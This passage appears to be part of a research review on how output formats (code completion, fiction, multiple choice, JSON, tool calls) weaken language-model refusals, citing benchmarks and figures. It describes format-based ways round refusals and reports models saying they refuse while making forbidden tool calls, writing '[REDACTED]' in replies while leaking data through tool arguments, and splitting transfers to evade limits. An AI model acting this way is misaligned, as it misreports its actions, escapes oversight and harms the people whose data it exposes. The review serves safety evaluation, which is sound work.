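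The criteria combine the views quite well. They measure what the output adds, and they replace an individual's claimed purpose with an estimate of how useful the request is to defenders and how often legitimate users make it. This avoids penalizing honest users for mentioning that they have permission, but it also ignores a defender's real need if that need is unusual.

The framework's ratings are expert judgments, and a developer would have to train a classifier to make them automatically. Each rating also covers only one prompt, so an attacker could split a harmful job into steps that each look acceptable.

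### Labelling a test set

Anyone who builds a test of wrapped requests has to adopt one of these views, if only by default. Judging by content is the easiest, because a tester can label each payload once and use that label for every task. People can also label payloads consistently. Two annotators who checked 400 of Chu and colleagues' texts had an agreement score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect. But the test will count a translation for a victim or a court as a failure.

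A labeller who judges by added capability has to compare the output with the payload and decide what is new. The prompt should specify what the user can already read or do, or the labeller will have to guess. The tester also needs separate labels for a faithful translation and for one that fills gaps or corrects errors.

Judging a request by its purpose requires several versions of the same prompt, each in a different setting, such as a court's translation service or an anonymous chat. The correct label can differ between settings even when the payload and task are the same. Evidence of the setting should come from a source the user cannot easily fake, such as the developer's instructions. Without such evidence, "unclear" is a more accurate label than "harmful".

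The choice of standard can change the result. In the earlier example, the model refused 80 bare requests and answered 24 of them harmfully when they were wrapped, giving a conditioned divergence of 30%. Suppose that 10 of those 24 answers were faithful translations of texts the user could already read and use. Only the other 14 count as failures under the added-capability standard, and the divergence falls to 17.5%. If 6 of the 24 prompts instead came with good evidence of a legitimate setting, 18 count as failures under the purpose standard, and the divergence is 22.5%.

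Whichever view testers choose, they should write it down as a rule for each prompt and check that the rule works. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this for its own policy. Each of 596 test prompts has a short rubric stating what counts as compliance. The researchers write sample responses, have people label them, and check that a grader using the rubric reaches the same verdicts. The prompts cover 225 parts of the Spec, an average of fewer than three per part, so the scores reveal little about the transformation exception. But the same procedure would work for a larger set of translations and summaries.

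The labels also affect how refusals are counted. The model in the example still refused 56 of the 80 requests when they were wrapped. Refusing was over-refusal for any prompt that asked for a translation a victim or a court needed, but all 56 refusals count as successes if every payload is harmful by definition.

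## Code completion and story continuation

A model asked to finish a program or story usually has to write some or all of the harmful content itself, whereas translation reworks text the user already has.

### How a completion differs from a question

A question says what the user wants, whereas a completion prompt is a piece of unfinished work. In a common form, it contains a function's signature (the line that gives its name and inputs) and a comment saying what the function does. A bakery customer could send this:

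```
def moonberry_tart():
    """Print every step of the recipe, with weights and oven times."""
```

A model that completes the function has to write out the recipe, even though the comment reads like documentation and the prompt contains no question to decline.

Other completion prompts include much more of the program. For example, *RMCBench* (Chen, Ning and colleagues, 2024) takes real malicious programs and replaces a section with a placeholder for the model to fill. The user already has most of the program, so the model adds less than it would from a signature alone.

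### Harm without a harmful sentence

A program can be harmful even if nothing in it sounds harmful. An intruder could steal files with the same script that their owner uses to back up a folder to another computer. The harm can also depend on code the model didn't write, because a function that is harmless by itself may complete a malicious program.

Young and Moody (2026) point out in *Code as a Weapon* that a program may be ready to run, while a person still has to act on an explanation. They had five AI judges sort 6,675 prompts into requests for runnable software and requests for knowledge. At least four judges agreed on 95.0% of the prompts, and the panel's labels matched those of an earlier panel of different models on 94% of the prompts that both judged. AI judges can therefore distinguish the two kinds of request quite reliably, but this doesn't show that they can recognize a harmful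 program.

A code completion should be compared with a bare chat request for the same program. In *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, Young and Moody (2026) cite their own unpublished test of 13 coding models, which nearly always refused to explain harmful techniques but refused less often to write the matching programs. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points, but it doesn't measure the effect of a wrapper, because an explanation and a program give the user different things.

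### Running the code instead of judging it

With code, a tester can sometimes check what happened without asking a judge. *RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested coding agents on about 4,000 risky operations in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they could do no damage. If the task was to delete a protected file, for example, a script checked whether the file was still there. Each test ended in a refusal, a failed attempt or a success.

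This works because each task has one known effect. RedCode also has 160 prompts that ask for malicious software by giving a signature and a comment. Such software can work in many ways, so Guo and colleagues had GPT-4 score how complete the code was and ran it through VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products. When GPT-4 was also the agent, the judge gave its code 66.9% for accuracy, but VirusTotal flagged only 5.6% of it. Guo and colleagues conclude that the models' malware was far less malicious than malware written by people, though antivirus products may also miss code they have never seen before.

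*Breaking the Code* (Saha, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines both methods. A judge decides whether the agent complied and whether the result is harmful, and a second agent then checks whether the harmful code is free of syntax errors and runs to the end. When GPT-4.1 had to complete a single malicious file, it complied in 98% of cases, and the result was harmful in 88%, free of syntax errors in 41% and runnable in 7%. The fall mostly reflects editing mistakes rather than caution. In about half of the single-file runs across all models, the agent failed at least once to replace the placeholder. Running the programs without judging their content would therefore have made GPT-4.1 look almost safe.

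### Plain requests and completions compared

In RedCode's signature-and-comment test, GPT-4 refused 13.8% of prompts, GPT-4o 19.4% and an early Claude Opus 98.9%. Guo and colleagues note that most of the models they tested refuse plain requests for malware in other benchmarks. They suggest that safety training covers code formats less well, and that the detail in their prompts may also have mattered. But they didn't test the same 160 requests in plain language, so the results don't show how much the format lowered refusals.

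Code in a prompt does not always weaken refusals. RedCode presented risky operations both as code and as descriptions in words, and agents refused more often when the prompt contained the code. Guo and colleagues suggest that the risk is harder to recognize in a description because the agent has to work out the code first.

RMCBench, also from 2024, compares more formats. Its 11 models refused 60.8% of requests that used words such as "virus" or "attack" and 28.4% of those that described a program's function without such words. They refused 15.4% of code completion requests and 7.3% of requests to translate malicious code into another programming language. The groups are not matched, because their prompts concern different programs. Still, removing the alarming words made a bigger difference (32 points) than going from a neutral description to a completion (13 points). A tester who compared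 only the requests containing alarming words with the completions might attribute the drop to the task when it came largely from the wording.

Saha and colleagues provide the best comparison so far. They gave agents plain requests in an empty folder, single files with a gap, and multi-file projects with one function missing. The table shows how often each model complied.

| Model | Plain request | Single file | Several files |
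|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 33% | 98% | 97% |
| o1 | 24% | 60% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78% | 97% | 93% |
| Qwen3-235B | 51% | 98% | 89% |
| Mistral Large | 77% | 57% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 56% | 85% |
| Average | 61% | 78% | 84% |

Subtracting each figure from 100% gives roughly the refusal rate. For example, GPT-4.1's refusal rate fell from 67% for plain requests to 3% for projects of several files. But the judge also counted an unfilled placeholder as a refusal, which may explain why Mistral Large and Llama seem to refuse more often with single files.

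The projects come close to forming matched pairs with the plain requests. Saha and colleagues had a model without safety training write a full project for each plain request, then removed one function. They don't report results pair by pair, but their averages put a lower limit on the conditioned divergence. If b is the refusal rate for plain requests and w is the rate for completions, then

conditioned divergence ≥ (b − w) / b,

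because at most w of the original refusals can have survived. For GPT-4.1 this gives (67.0 − 3.3) / 67.0, or about 95%, and for o1 about 54%. Some of this will be noise, since each prompt ran only once.

Wording does not seem to explain GPT-4.1's result. It complied with 15% of the plain requests that used alarming words and 51% of those that didn't, and even 51% is far below 97%.

A bigger problem is that the plain request is for a whole program, while the completion is for one function in a program the user already has. The judge is also instructed to count any completion as harmful, even if the added function is harmless by itself. The result is therefore strong evidence that these models would finish a malicious program they had refused to write, but weaker evidence that they would write all of it if given a different format. A better test would be to request the missing function in chat,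 or to put RedCode's 160 requests in plain language.

Comparing separate benchmarks can't fill this gap. Young and Moody reviewed 13 sets of malicious-code prompts and found that their content and labelling differ too much to compare their refusal rates. None of the 13 reported Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement among several labellers, for its refusal labels.

### Coding assistants

A coding agent is a model running in software that lets it read, edit and run files. Saha and colleagues found that six of seven models produced harmful code more often as agents than when asked directly. The average increase was 1.6-fold, although GPT-4.1's rate fell from 34% to 15%. In the transcripts, models sometimes refused, received an automatic message telling them to continue without asking a human, and then wrote the code as an "educational" example. That message pushes the model to comply,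 so the increase isn't due to the coding task alone.

Newer assistants refuse many harmful requests. Anthropic (2026) tested its models in Claude Code, its coding assistant, on 61 forbidden requests, such as writing malware, and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, running each ten times. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of the forbidden requests, Sonnet 5.5 85.2%, Opus 5.5 81.0% and Mythos 5.1 88.5%. Haiku 5.5 also helped with 98.9% of the permitted requests, up from 88.7% for Haiku 4.5, so its higher refusal rate didn't come from refusing everything. By contrast, the earlier Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more, according to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026).

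Anthropic gives no results for the same requests in chat, so these rates don't show how well refusals carried over. They also don't show whether the newer models would complete a half-written malicious file.

A refusal in a coding assistant may not come from the model. In *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of how well agents find security flaws, the provider's safety block interrupted 25.0% of Claude Code runs with Opus 4.8 and 42.4% of those with Opus 5. Some agents carried on after the block, and 7 of the 42 affected Opus 5 runs still succeeded. Anthropic's test of Haiku 5.5, by contrast, measured the model without its extra safeguards. Testers should record blocks separately from the model's own refusals, because a block is not evidence of what the model learned in safety training.

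Research from 2026 also suggests that coding assistants may assemble, over the course of a workflow, material that they refuse to provide in chat.

### Dark scenes and usable instructions

Crime novels, war stories and thrillers describe harmful acts, often from the point of view of the person committing them. An author stuck halfway through such a scene has a good reason to ask a model to continue it. A model that refused to continue whenever a character did something terrible would be of little use for these genres.

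Some people run into refusals when writing stories. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) studied story requests in WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with ChatGPT. After ChatGPT refused a sensitive prompt, 17% of users' next prompts repeated the same text within two hours, compared with 8% after other responses. For the average user, about 36% of these repeats were not refused again. Users choose which requests to repeat, so this figure doesn't measure how much refusals vary by chance, but it suggests that a single run is a poor test of whether a model refuses a story.

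A judge has to decide whether a story contains help that would work outside it. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) counts a response as fulfilling a request only if it has substantial content that directly helps with the request, regardless of any warnings. By this standard, a story reveals the recipe for moonberry tart if the baker reads out the weight of each ingredient and sets the oven temperature, even if most of the scene is about something else. It doesn't if she only throws "a little of this and a little of that" into a bowl. One practical check is to remove the characters and plot and see whether a stranger could bake the tart from what is left.

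Checking for instructions doesn't suit every kind of harm. If a user asks for hateful propaganda and the model writes it as a character's speech, the user can copy the speech out of the story. The judge then has to decide whether the speech would work as propaganda.

Some evidence suggests that models also respond more to whether a request asks for usable content than to its topic. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers took 265 refused requests for usable content and rewrote them to ask for an explanation of the same topic. Models answered 263 of the rewritten requests in all four tries. The sample included only the small share of refusals that the researchers had classed as movable, so the result may not hold for the most dangerous topics.

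### How much does fiction change refusals?

Few studies measure this directly. The closest older evidence comes from SORRY-Bench, which rewrites 440 unsafe requests in 20 ways. These include role play and five persuasion techniques, such as citing an authority or misrepresenting who is asking. The table shows how often each model fulfilled the original requests and how much the rewriting changed that rate, in percentage points.

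| Model | Original requests | Role play | Persuasion, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | +5 | +52 to +65 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | +4 | +37 to +64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22% | −4 | +23 to +38 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | +8 | +27 to +45 |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | 0 | +49 to +67 |
| Vicuna 7B | 35% | +19 | +22 to +42 |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | +30 | +5 to +22 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68% | +28 | 0 to +23 |

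Role play had little effect on the first five models, and with 440 requests, a change of 4 or 5 points could be due to chance. Persuasion had a far larger effect on these models. Role play had a larger effect than persuasion only on Mistral and OpenChat, which already fulfilled most of the original requests.

These models are outdated, and role play is a rough proxy for fiction because it may add only a persona. But the table shows why it is hard to interpret results from a prompt that combines a story with a persuasive argument. If GPT-4o complied much more often with such a prompt, the argument would be the more likely cause.

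Xie and colleagues took care over the judging. They had people label 7,040 responses, half of them to rewritten requests, and trained a small model on some of these labels. The model agreed well with the human labels on the rest (kappa 0.81). They also noticed that persuasive prompts sometimes produced a bulleted list that looked like help but didn't fulfil the request.

Researchers still use SORRY-Bench, but not always in a way that isolates the effect of fiction. The main results in *PsychoSafe* (2026) average 19 of the benchmark's rewritings, so they don't show the effect of any single one. Chu and colleagues' story-writing and extension tasks don't isolate the effect of fiction either, because the user supplies the harmful text.

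### Separating the story from the reason for it

A story prompt often gives the model a reason to comply, such as "I'm writing a novel", even when the user isn't deliberately trying to persuade it. *DeflectBench* (2026) asked models to produce misleading arguments about 80 claims and varied the stated purpose. GPT-5.5's refusal rate differed by nearly 100 percentage points between a request framed as coaching and one that stated an intent to manipulate. Across all models and prompts, the choice of claim changed the average refusal rate by only 11 points. A test of whether the story format itself affects refusals therefore has to hold the stated purpose constant.

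*Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (2026) offers a method for this. The researchers used Claude Fable 5.1 to change one feature of a request at a time and GPT-5.5 to check that the other important features had stayed the same. Across eight models, stating the facts the user wanted to hide raised the refusal rate from 49% to 65%, and stating the user's motive raised it from 55% to 63%. Only 13 to 39 edited prompts per feature passed the check, so isolating a single feature requires many starting prompts.

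A tester could study fiction in the same way with four versions of each request. The bakery's assistant would get a plain question about the tart, the same question from someone who says they are writing a novel, a scene to continue with no reason given, and the same scene with the novelist's explanation. Comparing the plain question with the unexplained scene would measure the effect of the story, and comparing the two questions would measure the effect of the reason. The fourth version would show whether the story and the reason together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

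## Multiple choice, forms and structured data

A form or a list of options may leave no place for a refusal, whereas a model writing a story or a program can always write a refusal instead. In chat, the bakery's assistant can decline to tell a customer how much sugar goes into moonberry tart. If the customer sends a form with a box for the sugar's weight in grams, the assistant has to enter a number, leave the box empty or ignore the form.

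A free-text field allows a refusal, because the model can write in it that it won't answer. A field that accepts only numbers doesn't, and neither does a list of four options that all answer the question. The model can usually refuse anyway by breaking the format, since most formats are only instructions. But when software enforces a format by blocking every word that doesn't fit, it can prevent a refusal that the model would otherwise have written.

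### Choosing the safer answer

For each malicious query in SG-Bench, Mou and colleagues generated one answer that complied and one that refused. They told models to prioritize harmlessness and asked which answer was better, so the correct choice was always the refusal. Claude 3 Haiku chose wrongly 4.3% of the time, GPT-3.5 Turbo 20.5% and Llama 3 8B 66.1%. When the same queries were open questions, each of these models gave harmful answers at most 2.1% of the time. When the models judged whether a single answer was safe, their error rates were 7.7%, 10.6% and 43.0%, respectively.

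Llama 3 8B scored below chance, which suggests something other than ignorance, such as a preference for one position or for answers that sound helpful. The scoring also exaggerates some failures because it counts a refusal to choose as a wrong answer. These refusals account for 13.9 of Llama 2 13B's 31.6 points of failure. The prompts for choosing and judging also required JSON, unlike the open questions, so the answer format changed along with the task.

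Adding three worked examples to the prompt cut Llama 3 8B's failure rate on the choice task from 66.1% to 23.4%. Much of the failure was therefore probably due to difficulty with the task itself. The examples helped eight of the 13 models on this task and hurt five, though Mou and colleagues write that examples helped almost all the models. GPT-4 Turbo's failure rate rose from 6.5% to 24.7%.

A year earlier, *Fake Alignment* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2023) tested 14 models on safety questions in both open-ended and multiple-choice form. On average, the models answered 94.7% of the open-ended questions safely but chose correctly on only 50.9% of the multiple-choice versions. They did almost as well on multiple-choice science questions (76.2%) as on open-ended ones (81.5%), so they could generally handle the format. Scoring may explain part of the gap on safety questions, because a model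 passed a multiple-choice safety question only if it chose correctly however the options were ordered. The paper describes this rule only for safety questions.

They then trained two of the models to give the safe answers to the open questions. Both reached 100% on those questions, but on the multiple-choice versions one model rose from 17.3% to 29.3% and the other fell from 10.7% to 6.7%. Learning to write the safe answer did little to help a model choose it from a list. Every multiple-choice question included a safe option, so the format didn't force these failures.

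More recent models show a gap in the same direction on other safety tests. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* (2026) compares multiple-choice and open answers from five leading models. On a test of social bias, 83.0% of multiple-choice answers and 99.2% of open answers were safe. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the figures were 33.7% and 53.3%. General knowledge scores were lower for open answers, at 76.2% compared with 85.4% for multiple choice, so the open answers were not simply marked more leniently. None of these tests measures refusals of harmful requests.

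The same study found that a test's format can change without the tester noticing. Software that split each task among several model calls nearly always dropped the answer options. The missing options changed the safety scores, and the change at first looked like an effect of splitting the task.

### When every option is harmful

In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen and colleagues wrote 300 harmful how-to questions in Chinese, split equally among five kinds of harm, and translated them into English. Each question has four options, all harmful. They tested 14 models in seven formats, each adding something to the one before. They ran one model both with and without reasoning, which makes 15 settings.

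The table shows the average rate of harmful responses by the stricter of their two measures, which requires concrete steps or similar practical help.

| What the prompt adds | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (open question) | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Four options | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| A label saying that the question is multiple choice | 20.7% | 23.7% |
| An instruction to select the most likely option | 35.4% | 33.4% |
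| A request to explain the choice in detail | 53.4% | 51.7% |
| A request for the concrete procedure | 33.4% | 47.6% |
| A request for a better method, if there is one | 31.6% | 44.1% |

Listing the options had a fairly small effect on average. The rate rose much more once the prompt presented the question as a choice and told the model to choose. Part of the rise at the explanation step comes from how the rate is measured, because a model that answers with only a letter can't give concrete steps.

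Harmful responses fell when the prompt demanded a procedure, which is surprising because the user is asking for more. The most likely reason is that such a prompt looks more like the harmful requests in safety training, while a request to compare options looks like an exam. But this doesn't explain why the fall was much smaller in English. By the broader measure, which also counts favouring or justifying a harmful option, Llama 3.1 8B went from 78.0% to 6.0% in Chinese and only from 70.0% to 49.7% in English. The difference may come from how the instructions read in each language.

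Results varied widely between models. On the Chinese questions, GPT-5's highest rate in any format, by the broader measure, was 1.7%, compared with 5.7% for Claude Sonnet 4, 43.3% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 72.3% for DeepSeek V3.2. GPT-5's rise from 0.3% on open questions is a change from one question to five, which could be chance. DeepSeek gave no harmful answers to the open questions, so if all its safe replies were refusals, its conditioned divergence was also 72.3%. In English, the highest rates were 4.3% for GPT-5 and 96.7% for DeepSeek.

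Chen and colleagues also had three models write 300 Chinese questions each. Claude Sonnet 4's peak rate rose to 57.0% on questions by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 95.7% on those by Qwen3-Max and 99.7% on those by GPT-5. These results are hard to interpret because many of the questions may have been less clearly harmful than the handwritten ones. With GPT-5's questions, 91.3% of Claude's responses counted as harmful as soon as the options appeared, before any instruction to choose. Chen and colleagues treat the model-written questions as a supplementary stress test and acknowledge that differences in wording and directness may have contributed to the higher rates.

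### The options and the instruction to choose

Chen and colleagues tested parts of the format with a detailed explanation separately, using GPT-4o and the Chinese questions. Removing the options but keeping the request to answer and explain lowered the broader rate from 31.0% to 8.7%. When the options were shuffled, GPT-4o picked the same content for 66.7% of the questions it complied with both times, compared with 25% by chance. Its choices therefore depended at least partly on the content of the options.

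In another test, the researchers kept the harmful questions but replaced the options with harmless, plausible ones. For four models, the stricter rate fell from 26.7–71.0% to 0.0–2.0%, although the models usually still chose an option. This suggests that the multiple-choice format alone does not make a model add harmful details. But the models could choose a harmless option instead of refusing, so this test doesn't show how often they would have refused.

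The options also make it harder to compare a forced choice with an open question, because they put harmful content into the prompt. The model then elaborates on that content, much as it does when a user asks it to extend a text. A user who lists four methods of fraud already knows more than one who asks how to commit it. A closer match would be a bare request, in ordinary chat, to compare the same four methods.

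Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, found that instructing a model to answer with a letter also reduces refusals. They used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and wrote open-ended versions without the answer options. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even for questions that Llama refused in most of its ten open-ended runs. When they varied the parts of the prompt, the letter instruction sharply reduced the estimated probability of a refusal, wherever they placed it.

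They counted a multiple-choice answer as a refusal only if the model's most likely first word wasn't one of the four letters. This would miss a model that named a letter and then declined to say more. They also measured refusals, whereas Chen and colleagues measured harmful answers. The findings are compatible if the instruction makes a refusal less likely and the options supply much of the harmful content.

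### Is choosing a harmful option itself harmful?

Choosing one of four options conveys at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information, far less than a page of instructions. How much the answer helps depends on what the user already has. A customer who asks which of four sugar weights is right for moonberry tart learns only one small part of the recipe. But if she already has four complete recipes and knows that one is genuine, a one-letter answer gives her the whole recipe.

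She can also ask several questions in a row. Suppose the oven has 256 possible settings. She could divide them into four groups, ask which group contains the right one, then divide that group the same way. Each answer leaves a quarter of the possibilities, so four one-letter answers would be enough to find the setting.

The WMDP questions have correct answers, so even a one-letter answer can give the user information. In multiple choice, Llama and Qwen were about as accurate on the questions they tended to refuse in open form as on the others, so they revealed knowledge they had otherwise withheld. But in most of Chen and colleagues' questions, all four options are ways of doing harm and the user asks which is most likely, so a bare letter tells the user little beyond the model's preference.

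For this reason, Chen and colleagues say they don't count a bare letter as harmful, even under the broader measure. But they may not have applied this rule consistently. When they stopped asking GPT-4o for an explanation and requested only the selected option, the rate fell only from 31.0% to 30.0%. Either GPT-4o repeated the text of the option or the judges counted the choice alone. The people who checked the judges used a looser rule that counted selecting any harmful option as harmful. The stricter measure avoids this problem and is better evidence of harm.

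A model that picks a harmful option may not act on it. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues against treating a model's answers to questions as evidence of how safely it behaves as an agent. A choice is more serious when software acts on it, for example by carrying out the selected option, because the harm then depends on the action, however short the answer.

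### Restoring room to refuse

The simplest remedy Chen and colleagues tried was to add a refusal as a fifth option. They tested it on the English questions, in the format that asks for a choice and an explanation. The table shows the rate of harmful responses by the broader measure.

| Model | Four harmful options | With a refusal option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 0.3% |
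| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 64.7% |

For DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max, this is strong evidence that the lack of a refusal option caused most of the failures. Both models could evidently detect that the questions were harmful, but they seldom refused unless refusal was on the list. Llama chose the new option only 2.0% of the time, which suggests that adding one helps only if the model has learned to use it. Llama refused in its own words 33.3% of the time, although the prompt hadn't offered that as an answer.

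Including a refusal option also signals to the model that refusing might be appropriate, much like telling it to check a text before translating it. The results cover only harmful questions, so they don't show how often models would choose the option for harmless ones. A developer who adds a refusal option to an exam-tutoring program would need to know how often that happens.

Chen and colleagues also tried a safety preamble, a general instruction about safety placed before the conversation. It lowered GPT-4o's rate from 34.3% to 1.3%, the same as the refusal option did. Developers can use a preamble without changing the form, but Chen and colleagues report this result only for GPT-4o.

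Finally, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful questions in the same format. After training on harmful examples alone, it also refused many harmless multiple-choice questions, so it had apparently learned to refuse the format. They then trained it on 210 harmful questions paired with refusals and 210 harmless ones in the same format. On new questions, its rate of harmful responses fell from 65.0% to zero. It refused none of the harmless questions and answered 93.3% of them correctly, up from 86.7%.

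The pilot used only 60 harmful test questions, and zero in 60 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. All the questions were in the format used for training, so the pilot doesn't show whether the new refusals carry over to other formats.

### Forms and JSON

Developers often need a model's output in a fixed structure that other software can read, so they supply a schema that lists the fields and what each may contain. OpenAI and Anthropic both allow a model to refuse without following the schema. OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured outputs*, says that refusals have a separate field because they do not have to fit the schema. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* says that a refusal takes precedence over the schema and that the service marks the response as a refusal.

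Testers have to record these signals because a refused request to Anthropic's service still returns the status code for success, and a program that ignores the refusal marker may treat the reply as a badly filled form. A badly filled form can also be mistaken for a refusal. OpenAI warns that its models always try to fit the schema and may invent values when the input is unrelated to it, and suggests telling the model what to return in such cases. If the bakery's assistant enters a false weight for the sugar, it has neither refused nor leaked the recipe.

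Few controlled studies have measured how answering in JSON or a table affects refusals. The nearest evidence concerns the format of the request. According to *Multi-Axis Refusal Modulation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B refused malicious requests much less often when they were written in the data formats JSON, YAML or TOML than when the same words were in prose. XML was an exception. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) suggests that tool descriptions in JSON may also weaken refusals. But Llama 3.1 8B dates from 2024, and in OpenAI's exercise with Anthropic, putting a request in JSON was mostly no longer enough on its own to prevent a refusal.

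The better-controlled studies of structured output measure ability rather than refusal. *The Format Tax* (2026) tested ten models with four output formats on tasks in mathematics, science, logic and writing. Most open models did worse with structured output, largely because of the instruction to use the format, while the performance of recent closed models barely declined. *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (2026) found no causal effect on GPT-4o's reasoning in 43 of 48 scenarios. In a refusal test, an open model that leaves a harmful form incomplete may therefore be bad at filling in forms rather than refusing. This explanation is less likely for a recent closed model.

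A tester could give the model the same form with and without a box for declining, and try both versions on harmless requests too. The box's wording matters because models can treat a field description as an instruction. Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, asked models to sort short workplace messages into categories with made-up names, and put the definitions either in the prompt or in the schema's field descriptions. When the prompt had the right definitions and the schema had the wrong ones, accuracy fell from 100% to 73.3% for GPT-5.5 and from 52.5% to 7.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. If the description of a "decline" box includes advice on when to use it, a rise in refusals may come from that advice instead of from having the option to decline.

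Lin also found that placing a reasoning field before the answer raised accuracy by 15 to 24 points for models that had room to improve. However, reasoning doesn't reliably help with safety choices. In SG-Bench, asking Claude 3 Haiku to reason first raised its failure rate on the choice task from 4.3% to 13.9%, and in Chen and colleagues' tests, reasoning only partly protected Qwen3-8B. It is still an open question whether a reasoning field helps a current model refuse to fill in a harmful form.

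## Refusals when the model can call tools

A tool call is also a kind of form, but software acts on what the model enters, whatever the model writes in the chat.

### From request to action

The tool specifications give each tool's name, its purpose and the arguments it takes. When the user makes a request, the model can reply in ordinary text, write a call, or do both. For the bakery customer who wants the moonberry recipe sent to a friend, the call might look like this:

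```
send_email(to="friend@example.com", body="Moonberry tart: 300 g flour, ...")
```

So far the model has only written text. A program around the model recognizes the call, runs the email tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model can then make another call or write a final reply.

This program runs the assistant's tool calls even when the accompanying text is a refusal. If the assistant writes "I can't share the recipe" and also writes the call, the email still goes out. Gupta and colleagues report two such cases from Gemma 3 27B, an open model. In one, the model declined to open a patient's record without a proper access request, but opened it in the same turn. In the other, it said it had only simulated a search of privileged legal files, but the log records a real search. The model may have written the call as an example, and the program ran it.

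### Scoring calls by rule

A tool call has a fixed structure, so a tester can often score it with a rule instead of a judge. The rule is a short function that reads the tool's name and arguments and returns yes or no. In the bakery example, the rule could flag any email that contains both an ingredient of the tart and that ingredient's weight. The rule always gives the same call the same verdict, which removes one source of noise.

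Gupta and colleagues wrote 20 rules for mock tools in finance, healthcare, education and law. Some flag calls that request protected data, and others flag calls that omit a required approval or send personal data to an unapproved recipient. A few search the call's arguments for words such as "bypass". These are less reliable, since similar keyword searches work poorly on chat replies.

Rules work best when the limit is a number, but they also have to catch split payments. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) simulated a bank that allows at most $1,000 per transfer and forbids splitting a payment to get around the limit. They tested two models from before 2025, so the rates they report are mostly of historical interest. In one example, a model without tools was asked to move $2,000 and replied that the amount was over the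 limit. With a working transfer tool, it made two transfers of $1,000, which a rule that checked each transfer separately would have allowed.

The tester also has to decide whether to count attempts or completed actions. In one group of prompts, Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden transfer 82% of the time when the bank's software blocked such transfers, but completed one only 41% of the time when the software allowed them. Counting attempts is better for judging the model, while counting completed actions is better for judging the whole system.

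### Words and calls in the same run

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) compared what models wrote with the tool calls they made in the same run. They gave six models mock tools in six settings, including a school, a law firm and a drug trial, and asked for data the models should not have accessed. In four of the settings, any call to a tool that holds sensitive data broke the rules. In the other two, whether a call broke the rules also depended on the arguments passed to the tool.

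Cartagena and Teixeira ran every request under three system prompts, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's message. The neutral prompt told the model to use the available tools to help the user. The safety prompt added instructions to check that an action was authorized and to explain a refusal instead of calling a tool. The tool-encouraging prompt instead added an instruction to call tools first and proactively. They also varied the wording of the request and whether software monitored or blocked forbidden calls, and repeated each combination three times. This gave 17,420 usable runs, 13,533 with harmful requests and the rest with legitimate ones.

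The table shows the share of harmful requests that led to no forbidden call. The last column excludes runs in which the model called no tool.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety prompt | Tool-encouraging prompt | Neutral prompt, only runs with a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 24% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 11% |
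| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 14% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 14% |

Mistakes in the rules explain little of this. The rules flagged 3.8% of the runs with legitimate requests, and most of those runs were DeepSeek's, which tended to fetch more than the task required. In one run, it looked up a single setting, as asked, and then requested the whole configuration.

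Cartagena and Teixeira were mainly interested in runs where the model made a forbidden call but then refused in its final reply and revealed no personal data there. Under the safety prompt they found 219 such runs, about 5% of the harmful requests, and every model had some. In 167 of them the model made just one forbidden call. Almost half came from the law firm, where words like "privileged" may have prompted a refusal in the text without stopping the call.

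Under the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs in which it refused, or 79.3%. This rate was 7.2% for Claude and between 34.3% and 53.2% for the other models. These rates are shares of refusals, not of all harmful requests. GPT-5.2's 211 runs are about 28% of the harmful requests it received under that prompt, and it did not refuse most of the remaining requests.

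The order of events also matters, because Cartagena and Teixeira scored the reply that the model wrote after its last call. Many of these runs may therefore be cases where the model looked something up, saw that it was private and withheld it. The tool-encouraging prompt included the instruction to "call the relevant tools first". Cartagena and Teixeira answer that the query has already reached the database by then. That is a fair point if the model had no right to open the record, but withholding the record from the user is still a smaller failure than handing it over.

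In some runs, GPT-5.2 wrote "[REDACTED]" in place of personal data in its reply but put the real data in the arguments of a tool call. A monitor that read only the replies would have missed the disclosure.

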